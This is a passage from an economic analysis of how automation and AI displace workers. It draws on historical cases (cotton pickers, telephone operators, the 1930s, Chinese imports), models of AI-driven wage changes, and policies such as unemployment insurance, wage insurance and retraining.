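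International Harvester began selling a mechanical cotton picker in 1948, and over the next two decades hand picking disappeared. Earlier economists thought better jobs had drawn the pickers away, and one study attributed 79 per cent of the decline to factory wages and 21 per cent to machines. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, argued that if workers had been leaving for better jobs, growers would have had to pay the rest more. Instead, the rate for picking a pound of cotton fell by 31 per cent in real terms between 1949 and 1964. Grove and Heinicke concluded that falling demand for pickers did more than rising wages elsewhere to reduce hand picking. Demand fell because of both the machines and federal programmes that paid growers to plant less cotton.

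Yields rose by 81 per cent over the same years, so a picker could probably gather more in an hour, and hourly pay may have fallen by less than 31 per cent. Lower prices still helped little. Raw cotton became 16 per cent cheaper in real terms, but if cotton makes up a tenth of a shirt's price, the shirt becomes only 1.6 per cent cheaper. The federal government subsidised the machines, while petitions for retraining or relocation aid for the pickers failed. Many of those who went north were African Americans, who were also escaping segregation. Others stayed, which may partly explain why pockets of poverty persisted in the South.

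Farm employment fell most between 1945 and 1970, from 16 to 4 per cent of workers, while factories, builders and shops were hiring. For those who left farming, this timing probably mattered as much as the price of food. A man who left a farm in 1955 had a much better chance of finding other work than one who left in 1932.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its staff were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a board. Most were young white women born in America, and about 4 per cent of all working women in that group were operators. Then AT&T introduced dial telephones, which let callers connect themselves. The company's local subsidiaries needed two or three years to prepare, but the changeover took minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday.

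Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the switches. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched before the 1940 census. Because cities switched at different times, the researchers could compare each one, before and after its switch, with cities of similar size that still had manual exchanges. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar city ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

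After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young operators there fell at once by 50 to 80 per cent, but young women in these cities were as likely to have a job as before.

| Change after the switch, percentage points | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Working women employed as operators | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Working women employed as typists or secretaries | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Working women employed in restaurants | +1.2 | +0.5 |
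| All women who had a job | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The older group moved partly into office jobs that paid about the same, and the younger group mostly into lower-paid restaurant work. Newspapers also carried about 20 per cent more advertisements for typists and waitresses after a switch, which suggests that employers were creating jobs for women who would once have become operators.

The estimate in the last row of the table has a margin of error wide enough to include a fall in employment as large as the whole loss of operator jobs. Young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities where the Great Depression was worst, and cities that depended on manufacturing also adjusted less well.

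Women were hard to trace between censuses because they changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to find 27,000 existing operators in the next census. They compared these women with working neighbours of similar age and background, and with operators in cities that had not switched. Ten years on, women in cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for roughly half of the operator jobs this older group lost. Women in the switched cities who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved down the pay scale.

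These averages understate the cost to a woman who wanted to keep her job, because they include many who would have left anyway. Up to 40 per cent of operators quit in a typical year. A 1933 survey by the Labor Department's Women's Bureau covered 78 operators a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, leaving about a third in neither group.

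Telephone users gained little when dialling replaced operators. Newspapers usually reported higher rates when a city switched, and dialling saved about 2.4 seconds a call, or less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. AT&T ran 79 per cent of American telephones by the early 1930s, so few customers could go elsewhere. Rates might have risen even more without the machines, since operators had more possible connections to handle as each network grew. But no visible price cut offset the operators' losses, and the rest of the economy still absorbed the younger women. New jobs can therefore appear even when prices don't fall, which the theory of compensation through lower prices doesn't predict.

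### The 1930s

In 1927, two years before the crash, the secretary of labor, James J. Davis, was warning about workers displaced by machinery. By 1933 a quarter of American workers were unemployed, up from about 3 per cent in 1929, and many people blamed technology. John Maynard Keynes had popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in 1930, though he thought the problem would be temporary. The Technocrats, a movement of engineers, argued that machines had made the price system obsolete.

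The collapse of spending and the failure of thousands of banks explain the unemployment of the Depression much better than machines do. Still, the 1920s had given people reason to wonder where the savings from machines had gone. Output per worker in manufacturing rose about 43 per cent between 1919 and 1929, by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's later reckoning, while consumer prices in 1929 were within 2 per cent of their 1922 level.

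Gardiner Means, an economist advising the secretary of agriculture, thought the answer lay in how large firms set prices. In a report that the Senate published in 1935, he distinguished prices that move with supply and demand from "administered" prices, which a firm sets and then holds for long periods. Firms with administered prices respond to weak demand by making less and laying people off. His clearest contrast came from farming:

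| 1929 to early 1933 | Change in price, per cent | Change in output, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | −63 | −6 |
| Farm implements | −6 | −80 |

Between 1929 and 1933, plough prices fell by about 6% and crop prices by about 63%, so a farmer had to give up about two and a half times as much of his crop for a new plough. Plough makers kept their prices nearly steady but lost most of their sales, and many of their workers lost their jobs.

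Means's theory has two weaknesses. People stop buying durable goods in a slump whatever the price, because an old plough will last another year, so rigid prices can't explain the whole fall in output. The economists George Stigler and James Kindahl also showed in 1970 that the prices buyers paid were more flexible than the list prices in official statistics. Still, later research on sticky prices supports the general point that many firms are slow to pass on changes in cost.

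In *Income and Economic Progress* (1935), Harold Moulton, president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, argued that too much of the gain from higher productivity had gone to well-off people, who saved it. Ordinary families could not buy much more, so firms had little reason to build new factories, and the savings pushed up share prices instead. He proposed that firms pass on their gains as lower prices.

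Moulton preferred price cuts to pay rises because they reach everybody. If an industry that employed 5 per cent of all workers saved $1,000 per worker, raising pay would give its own workers $1,000 each and everyone else nothing. If it cut prices instead, and everyone bought the same amount, each worker in the country would gain $50, including farmers and people in industries where productivity wasn't rising. Someone who had lost her job to a machine would also gain only $50.

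Voluntary price cuts relied on firms seeing that lower prices were in their own interest, but many firms did not stand to gain. A firm that cuts its price by 10 per cent takes in more money only if it sells over 11 per cent more. Federal policy had also worked against price cuts, because the National Recovery Administration let industries agree on codes that often kept prices up, until the Supreme Court ended the scheme in May 1935.

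Consumer prices fell by about 24 per cent between 1929 and 1933, which helped people who kept their jobs and hours. The unemployed gained little, and unemployment did not drop below 10 per cent until 1941. Losing work to machines also did workers more harm during the slump. Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, found that mechanised farms kept shedding workers during the Depression, but many of those workers ended up in subsistence farming because the towns had no jobs for them. In normal times they would have moved into more productive work.

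### Chinese imports after 2000

Imports from China grew quickly after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the surge levelled off around 2010. Like automation, this trade eliminated American factory jobs and lowered prices for American shoppers, and economists have measured both effects.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. They estimate that import competition lowered the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, 55 per cent of the total fall. Other employers made up for little of this loss, so overall employment fell by about 1.3 points, or 86 per cent as much. The losses remained nine years after imports levelled off. They also found that low-wage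 workers lost the most earnings and that few people moved away.

Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What are the Price Effects of Trade?*, estimate that when China's share of a market rose by 1 percentage point, American consumer prices fell by 1.91 per cent. Most of the fall came from American firms cutting their markups to compete. In a 2020 brief for the Cato Institute, they put the benefit to consumers at $411,464 for each job lost, with a range of about $288,000 to $478,000. Prices fell most for the kinds of goods that poorer households buy.

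Davis and von Wachter estimate that a worker loses 1.4 to 2.8 years of earnings in a mass layoff, so someone who earned $40,000 a year would have lost between $56,000 and $112,000. For every million jobs lost, consumers gained about $411 billion, or about $1,400 for each of 300 million Americans.

| | Gain from lower prices | Lost earnings |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans, per job lost | $411,000 | $56,000 to $112,000 |
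| One person who kept her job | $1,400 | none |
| One worker who lost her job | $1,400 | $56,000 to $112,000 |

Consumers gained about four to seven times what the laid-off workers lost. Lower prices made up between 1 and 3 per cent of a laid-off worker's loss, or twice that if two million jobs were lost. In an article for the LSE, Jaravel and Sager say that the gains were large enough to compensate everyone who lost a job, but that finding and paying them would be hard in practice.

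The country gained less than the first row suggests. When an American firm cuts its markup, its owners lose what shoppers save on every item the firm would have sold anyway. If three-quarters of the $411,000 came out of American profits, the net gain would be about $103,000 a job, close to the workers' loss. That may help explain why Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* describes the national benefits as positive but small. Autor and colleagues find that average real incomes fell in a substantial share of commuting zones, even with generous estimates of what consumers saved.

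The job losses are also disputed. AEI's *You Autor Know* objects that comparing places shows only how exposed areas did relative to others. If a factory closes in one town and the country hires more people elsewhere, the comparison records a loss even when national employment hasn't changed. Bertrand (2021) questions how much of the national decline in manufacturing the surge in Chinese imports explains, but accepts that it may have harmed some communities for a long time. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, treats Chinese imports as a secondary cause of the lost factory jobs, behind new technology and a shift in spending towards services. These objections concern the national total and do little to weaken the evidence that the hardest-hit places stayed poorer for years.

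Automation tends to lower prices more slowly than Chinese imports do. An imported toaster is already cheap when it reaches the shop, and American rivals have to respond. The savings from automation go first to the firm that automates, which may be slow to pass them on to customers, as AT&T was. Automation may be better than imports for American jobs, because the owners and suppliers who receive the savings are more likely to be American and to spend some of the money at home.

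Geography may matter most. Chinese competition hit towns that depended on one or two industries, where laid-off workers had few other employers to try. AI mostly affects office work, which is more common in large cities with many kinds of employer. Young women who started work after telephone operators' jobs were automated did well in cities like that, except during a depression.

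## Models of how long an AI transition would last

In the American cases, the gap lasted from no time at all to two decades or more. In economists' models of AI, the gap is large when machines take over a lot of work but save little money, and long when investment, job changes or retraining are slow. The models measure pay by the quantity of goods it buys and assume that prices fall as soon as costs do, so any delay in price cuts would make the gap worse than they predict.

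### How automation lowers and raises wages

Many of these models build on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a long list of tasks. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) explains that automation then has two opposite effects on wages. The displacement effect lowers wages because the same number of people compete for fewer tasks. The productivity effect raises them because cheaper production increases output and demand for the tasks that people still do.

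Suppose workers earn 60 per cent of national income and the owners of capital (such as machines, buildings and software) earn 40 per cent. Firms automate tasks that make up 5 per cent of all costs, and machines do them for 30 per cent less. Each task keeps its share of total spending, and everyone stays in work.

1. Firms save 30 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1.5 per cent of all costs, so the economy makes about 1.5 per cent more with the same people and machines.
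2. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 55 per cent. All the pay for the automated tasks now goes to the owners of the machines, however little the machines save.
3. The average wage is workers' share of output divided among the same number of people. It becomes 1.015 × 55/60, or 0.93 of its old level, a fall of 7 per cent.
4. The existing capital now has to cover more tasks, so owners can charge about 14 per cent more for it (1.015 × 45/40). This encourages them to build more.
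5. Once they have built enough to bring the return back to its old level, the whole saving goes to workers. A saving of 1.5 per cent of all costs, spread over the 60 per cent that workers receive, raises wages by 2.5 per cent.

These steps use approximations. They ignore the higher cost of capital in the first step, for example. Solving the same model exactly gives similar results:

| Change from the start, per cent | Approximate | Exact |
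|---|---|---|
| Output, before capital grows | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Wage, before capital grows | −7 | −7.2 |
| Wage, after capital has grown | +2.5 | +3.3 |

The first fall in wages is larger than the eventual gain because the machines are only 30 per cent cheaper than workers. They would have to be about 84 per cent cheaper, by the exact calculation, to keep the average wage steady without new capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that replace workers without saving much "so-so".

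### How long capital takes to catch up

In the exact version of the example, the wage returns to its starting level when the capital stock is 18 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and the full gain arrives when it is 27 per cent larger. The time this takes depends on how much people invest. If the capital stock is worth three and a half years of national income, each extra 1 per cent of capital costs 3.5 per cent of a year's income.

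| Extra growth in capital, per cent a year | Extra investment at first, per cent of national income | Years until the wage recovers | Years until the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 17 | 24 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

If capital grew by an extra 2 per cent a year, a worker would lose about 0.3 of a year's pay before her wage recovered. Ignoring interest, higher wages would make up for this loss by about year 19. Allen explained Engels' pause similarly, arguing that British wages were held down until owners had saved enough to equip the new industries.

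Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the least demanding are automated first. Wages rise at first because machines make the economy more productive, then fall as workers crowd into the few tasks that remain.

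Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 61 per cent of tasks automated. Without new capital, workers would stop being scarce once automation reached about 82 per cent of tasks. An extra worker would then be worth no more than an extra machine, and by their formula the wage would be 64 per cent below its starting level. New capital raises that threshold, so the outcome depends on whether automation or capital grows faster.

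| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | They grow at about 2 per cent a year, like output |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then slow progress on hard ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before the end |
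| AGI in 5 years | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |

Years 3 to 9 are only the worst period in the bout of automation. Wages start growing again in year 9, but from a collapsed level, so they don't get back to where they began until later. If machines take over every task, wages never recover in this model, however much people save.

Faster automation raises long-run wage growth up to a point. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow about twice as fast as automation removes the remaining tasks, as long as it removes less than 9 per cent of them a year. Above that rate, capital doesn't grow fast enough to keep up, and wage growth slows. Above 18 per cent a year, wages collapse and don't recover. Land and minerals make the outlook for wages worse because people can't produce more of them. When such resources take 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about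 ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and workers stop being scarce after 25 years.

Korinek and Suh's model has no consumer prices. It has one product, which stands for everything the economy makes, and they measure wages in units of that product. It also has only one household, which owns all the capital and does all the work, so when wages collapse it can live on the income from its machines. The model therefore shows how far wages might fall, but not which households would struggle to pay rent.

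Wabenga Yango reaches a more optimistic result by assuming that AI mostly makes workers more productive. In his model, better AI raises real wages unless firms can replace workers with AI much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Firms add a constant markup to their costs, so prices fall as soon as costs do. Since wages don't fall initially and prices adjust without delay, the average worker faces no gap between lost pay and cheaper goods.

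### Moving to another occupation

The average wage can recover while people in the occupations that AI affects most stay badly off. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) studies whether they can escape this by changing occupation. Fan assumes firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost, so the model leaves out the capital shortage that drives Korinek and Suh's results.

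Fan measures how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill 862 American occupations need. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o model to assess the occupations' 19,200 tasks, Fan estimates that AI could do about a third of them. These tasks are concentrated in occupations that need similar skills, so the jobs a data analyst could most easily move to are also exposed to AI. Earlier machines and software affected manual jobs in the same way. Fan estimates that this clustering reduces workers' mobility by a third.

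Workers are also slow to change occupations. Fan's estimates imply that if pay in one occupation rose by 10 per cent relative to others, the number of people in it would grow by less than 1 per cent in the short run and by about 30 per cent eventually.

When automation spread gradually, changing occupation recovered about half of workers' wage losses. If AI spread as far as earlier automation by 2030, moving would recover only about a third. For example, if an occupation's pay would fall by 30 per cent relative to others with nobody able to leave, the loss would be 15 per cent with gradual adoption and 20 per cent with rapid adoption. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer systems can do more of these tasks, so the exposed group is probably larger than Fan estimated.

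This model also has no consumer prices, and workers spend exactly what they earn. The lack of prices matters less here because Fan compares workers with one another. If everybody's shopping became 5 per cent cheaper, the analyst's loss relative to a nurse would be the same. However, the comparison leaves out unemployment, savings and differences in what people buy.

### Queues for retraining

In *Too fast to adjust*, Eduardo Levy Yeyati fixes the final amount of automation and varies only its speed. Firms eventually automate 35 per cent of work and have already automated a tenth of that at the start, so the equivalent of about 31.5 per cent of the workforce still has to find other work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one.

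Displaced workers have to pass through a retraining system with limited places. If U is the number of people waiting or training and Z is the most the system can return to work in a year, the number who finish each year is

M = Z (1 − e^(−1.26 U/Z))

Without congestion, a worker finishes at a rate of 1.26 a year, or in about nine and a half months on average. The table shows the formula's results when the system can handle 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year and the queue length is constant.

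| People in the queue, per cent of the workforce | Finishing each year, per cent of the workforce | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2 years |
| 10 | 2.6 | Nearly 4 years |

At their peaks, the slow path displaces 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, which the system can just about handle, and the fast path displaces 8.75 per cent. As the queue of displaced workers grows, some give up and move to disability benefits or early retirement. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently is 8 per cent on the slow path and 26 per cent on the fast one. In a workforce of 164 million, that would be about 4 million people on the slow path and 13 million on the fast one.

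Each person in the queue also delays everyone else. At the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker costs society about 2.5 years of average earnings, and other people in the queue bear just over half of that. An employer deciding when to automate has no reason to consider those people's losses.

Levy Yeyati calculates how much productivity would have to rise for the fast path's gains to outweigh its losses. It would have to rise by 7.2 per cent if time outside work has some value to people, and by 12 per cent if only market output counts. The outside estimates he uses for AI's gains range from 1.4 to 9.4 per cent, so only those near the top reach even the lower threshold. That threshold varies from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, depending on how much work firms eventually automate. He also has to assume the system's capacity, which nobody has measured for the whole economy.

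Levy Yeyati measures earnings in years of average pay and leaves out consumer prices. His calculation counts the productivity gain as soon as firms adopt AI, whoever receives it. If the gain took three years longer to appear, the 7.2 per cent threshold would rise to about 8.1 per cent at his discount rate of 4 per cent a year. Cheaper goods could make a new job more attractive and persuade some people to keep waiting, but the model cannot capture either effect.

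### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed recent model comes from the research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. The first group works in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which the model classes as cognitive, and makes up 62 per cent of American workers. AI can take over some of their tasks. The second group includes builders, electricians and care workers. In the model, AI doesn't take over any of their tasks before 2030. Displaced cognitive workers mostly have to find jobs in the second group.

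| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI, per cent | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Output compared with no AI, per cent | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Average wage compared with no AI, per cent | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI, per cent | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other occupations' wage compared with no AI, per cent | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
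| Unemployment among cognitive workers, per cent | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment among all workers, per cent | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Without AI, unemployment in the model is 2.9 per cent among cognitive workers and 3.8 per cent overall. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the typical answers about AI's progress produced results close to the substantial scenario.

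The results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in what owners can charge for using it. They chose a fairly high figure because firms can build data centres in a year or two with money from around the world. The table shows how the average wage in 2030 changes with this assumption.

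| Rise in capital for each 1 per cent rise in its price | Substantial scenario, per cent | Extreme scenario, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | −9.2 |
| 3 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| 6 | +3.7 | +18.3 |
| Unlimited | +5.6 | +30.1 |

With a low figure, AI makes the average worker poorer than she would have been without it. Delays to planned data centres are a reason to take the first row seriously. Korinek and colleagues also combine the first row's assumption with the substantial scenario's AI progress and the extreme scenario's disruption. Output is then 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of output.

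The other test varies how fast cognitive workers' wages fall when demand for them drops. In the main version, the gap between the actual wage and the one that would keep everyone employed halves each year. The table shows the extreme scenario at other speeds. The last column is wages multiplied by employment, an estimate of the group's total pay.

| Share of the wage gap left after a year, per cent | Cognitive wage, per cent | Unemployment among cognitive workers, per cent | Total pay of cognitive workers, per cent |
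|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −42.2 | 2.6 | −43 |
| 50 | −11.5 | 17.9 | −31 |
| 75 | −2.9 | 21.7 | −28 |
| 90 | +2.8 | 24.0 | −26 |

If wages adjust at once, nearly everybody keeps a job but takes a pay cut of about two-fifths. If wages barely move, most cognitive workers are as well off as before, but almost a quarter are unemployed. American employers usually cut jobs before wages, which makes the lower rows more realistic for people already in work. Cognitive workers as a group lose less when their wages are slow to fall, but the unemployed bear most of the loss.

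The model stops in 2030, partly because it leaves out advances in robots, so it shows how deep a gap could become by then but not how long it would last. The scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Korinek as saying that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a web page where readers can try their own assumptions, unemployment stays within its historical range unless growth is faster than any on record.

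That reassurance may be too strong, because some of the model's assumptions make the transition easier than it would be in practice. In the model, a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns as much as everyone else there, whereas Pennsylvania's laid-off workers were still earning about a quarter less than expected after five years. Layoffs also don't reduce total spending in the model, which rules out the kind of spiral described in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

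### Adding a delay in prices

The Anthropic scenarios also leave out any delay in consumer prices, because in them firms compete perfectly and pass on each saving in full and at once. In the year before 2030, AI lowers the economy's costs by about 0.2 per cent in the modest scenario, 1.3 per cent in the substantial one and 6.3 per cent in the extreme one. If firms passed on every saving a year late, while jobs and pay in dollars stayed the same, prices in 2030 would be roughly that much higher.

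| Real wage in 2030 compared with no AI, per cent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, prices fall at once | +0.7 | +2.1 | +9.7 |
| Average, prices a year late | +0.5 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| Cognitive, prices fall at once | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Cognitive, prices a year late | +0.2 | −1.6 | −17 |

A one-year delay between falling costs and falling prices hardly matters if AI progresses slowly, but in the extreme scenario it removes about two-thirds of the average worker's gain, because the gap between prices and costs widens when costs fall faster. Slower sales could also lead to job losses, which this calculation does not include.

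Treating the whole economy as one product also hides changes in relative prices. In the extreme scenario, Baumol's cost disease would probably make an hour of care or plumbing about a third more expensive than it would be without AI. A cognitive worker who kept her job on 11.5 per cent less pay could then afford about a third fewer hours of such work (0.885 / 1.336 = 0.66), even if prices fell without delay.

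## Policies that replace lost income

A government can protect displaced workers by paying them until their wages catch up with the cost of living. The dismissed worker in the household example would need payments of 40 in the first year and 35, 27, 19, 11 and 3 in the next five to keep affording her old basket. The total is 135, or 1.35 times her old yearly pay. No American programme pays nearly that much for that long.

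### The cost of filling the gap

For a worker who used to earn $50,000, the payments add up to $67,500. If the basket's price index had fallen to 85 at once, $37,500 would have been enough.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, about 1.1 million Americans a year lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025. Filling a gap of $67,500 for each of them would cost about $74 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of national output. The true figure would be lower, because many of them soon earned as much as before. The extreme Anthropic scenario implies about 14 million more unemployed people than without AI, and filling the same gap for each would cost about $930 billion.

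A payment that filled the gap exactly would follow a simple rule:

payment = old pay × (cost of basket now / cost of basket before) − present pay

The payment would shrink as the worker's pay rose or prices fell, and would stop by itself in year 7. But every extra dollar she earned would reduce the payment by a dollar, so she would gain nothing from finding a better job. Actual programmes avoid this problem by covering only part of the loss for a limited time, and they don't adjust for falling prices.

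The table shows what three kinds of programme would give her if she started her new job straight away. The last column leaves out anything she receives beyond what she needs.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Gap filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment needed | 40 | 35 | 27 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 135 |
| Unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wage insurance: half the pay gap for two years | 20 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
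| The same, with a $10,000 limit | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| $1,000 a month for everyone | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 105 |

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay while she has no job, so the dismissed worker gets nothing from it once she accepts a lower wage. If she instead looks for work for 26 weeks before starting the same job, she earns 30 in the first year, 70 less than her old pay. Benefits worth half her old pay during those weeks would replace 25 of the missing 70.

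Many states pay less than that. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop after 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 per cent of average weekly wages. On those figures, a Florida worker on average pay would receive less than 4 of the 70.

Unemployment insurance also misses many of the people AI is likely to affect first. Applicants generally need about a year of earnings, which excludes many new graduates, and freelancers usually have no employer paying into the system for them. Young people who have never been hired have no lost wage to insure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, almost 75 per cent of people who might have qualified in 2022 didn't apply.

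Workers who do qualify usually start receiving benefits within a few weeks of a claim, but expanding the system takes longer. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems and took months to set up emergency extensions during the pandemic. A permanent programme called Extended Benefits is supposed to add 13 to 20 weeks where unemployment is high, but the conditions that activate it work so badly that Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times.

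The evidence suggests that higher benefits do discourage people from looking for work, as critics argue, but only slightly at current levels. Equitable Growth cites a study of Californian records from 2000 to 2020 that found little effect on labour supply, and Anthropic cites similar findings for the extensions during the Great Recession and the pandemic. These findings don't show what would happen if benefits replaced most of a worker's pay for several years.

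Generous benefits would also help other workers by keeping up spending. In the example based on *The AI Layoff Trap*, a dismissed worker recovered 30 of the 100 she lost in pay, and her industry lost 35 of sales. If benefits raised the amount she recovered to 60, the industry would lose 20 of sales.

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. According to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), it would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and create a jobseeker's allowance for people who don't qualify for them now, including gig workers. It expands a 2025 bill that, according to BillTrack50, would require states to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks and replace at least half of previous earnings.

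The new bill would also allow 52 weeks of benefits when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Anthropic recommends automatic extensions in its plan for unemployment of about 10 per cent. Those thresholds suit a recession better than a gradual loss of office jobs. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, unemployment is only 4.6 per cent in 2030. The rate can even fall while jobs disappear, as it did over the year to November 2026. Anthropic therefore advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour force participation too.

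### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays a worker part of the difference between her old wage and a lower new one. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 or over as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs because of imports. Payments covered up to half of the difference for two years, with a $10,000 limit in total. Workers qualified only if their new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

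The dismissed worker would reach the limit at the end of the first year, with about 15 per cent of her gap filled. Most recipients lost less pay than she did. Recipients got an average of about $5,600 in total, and 85 per cent never reached the limit.

Wage insurance also gives people more reason to search hard for work and to accept jobs they would otherwise turn down. If a worker who used to earn $50,000 gets an offer of $30,000, the subsidy makes it worth $40,000 for as long as the payments last. But she may settle for a bad job and still be badly paid when the subsidy ends.

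Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied wage insurance using records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Eligibility starts at 50, so they compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Other rules also change at 50. Disability benefits, for example, become easier to get, which could lead some people to stop working. To remove these effects, they measured the same difference at firms whose applications for trade assistance had failed, and subtracted it.

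Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four years. Workers just under the age limit earned $68,630 over those four years, and eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so a quick return can make up for accepting a lower offer. Eligible workers' new jobs seemed no worse than those of other displaced workers, but they were no more likely to move into a different industry, which supporters of the scheme had hoped they would do.

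The programme appears to have paid for itself. For each eligible worker, the government saved about $10,800 through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. It spent roughly $3,000 on subsidies and $150 on administration, for a net gain of about $7,700.

A national scheme might not do as well. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people making new claims for unemployment benefit were eligible, so they could find work sooner without much effect on anyone else. If millions of people had the same incentive, some would take jobs that others would have got, and employers might offer lower wages because the government would make up half the difference. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't cover these effects.

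Evidence on wage insurance from outside the United States is weaker. A Canadian trial paid 75 per cent of the difference between old and new pay for two years but had only modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few took part. The results of both schemes reflect these restrictions more than the subsidy. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, found that, in Virginia, wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects, which also makes the American results look less exceptional.

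Wage insurance payments begin when a worker takes a new job and shrink as the worker's pay recovers. In the household example, they stop at the end of year 2, just before prices begin to fall. People who can't find work get nothing, and they would be the largest group in need if AI caused mass unemployment.

The think tank Third Way proposes a federal scheme for workers above a certain age who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. Anthropic would introduce wage insurance even at about 5 per cent unemployment. Based mainly on the American study, it expects savings on benefits and extra income tax to fund the insurance.

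### Retraining

Retraining is meant to raise a worker's later pay, so it does little to close the gap in the first years unless someone also pays her while she studies. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for courses, and workers who took them could receive unemployment benefits for up to three years. Between 2009 and 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on about 341,000 people, or about $27,000 each.

The programme reached few of the people it was meant to help. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a 1962 law set rules so strict that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the allowances and judged applications more strictly. The approval rate fell from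 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years. The programme lapsed in 2022 when Congress failed to renew it.

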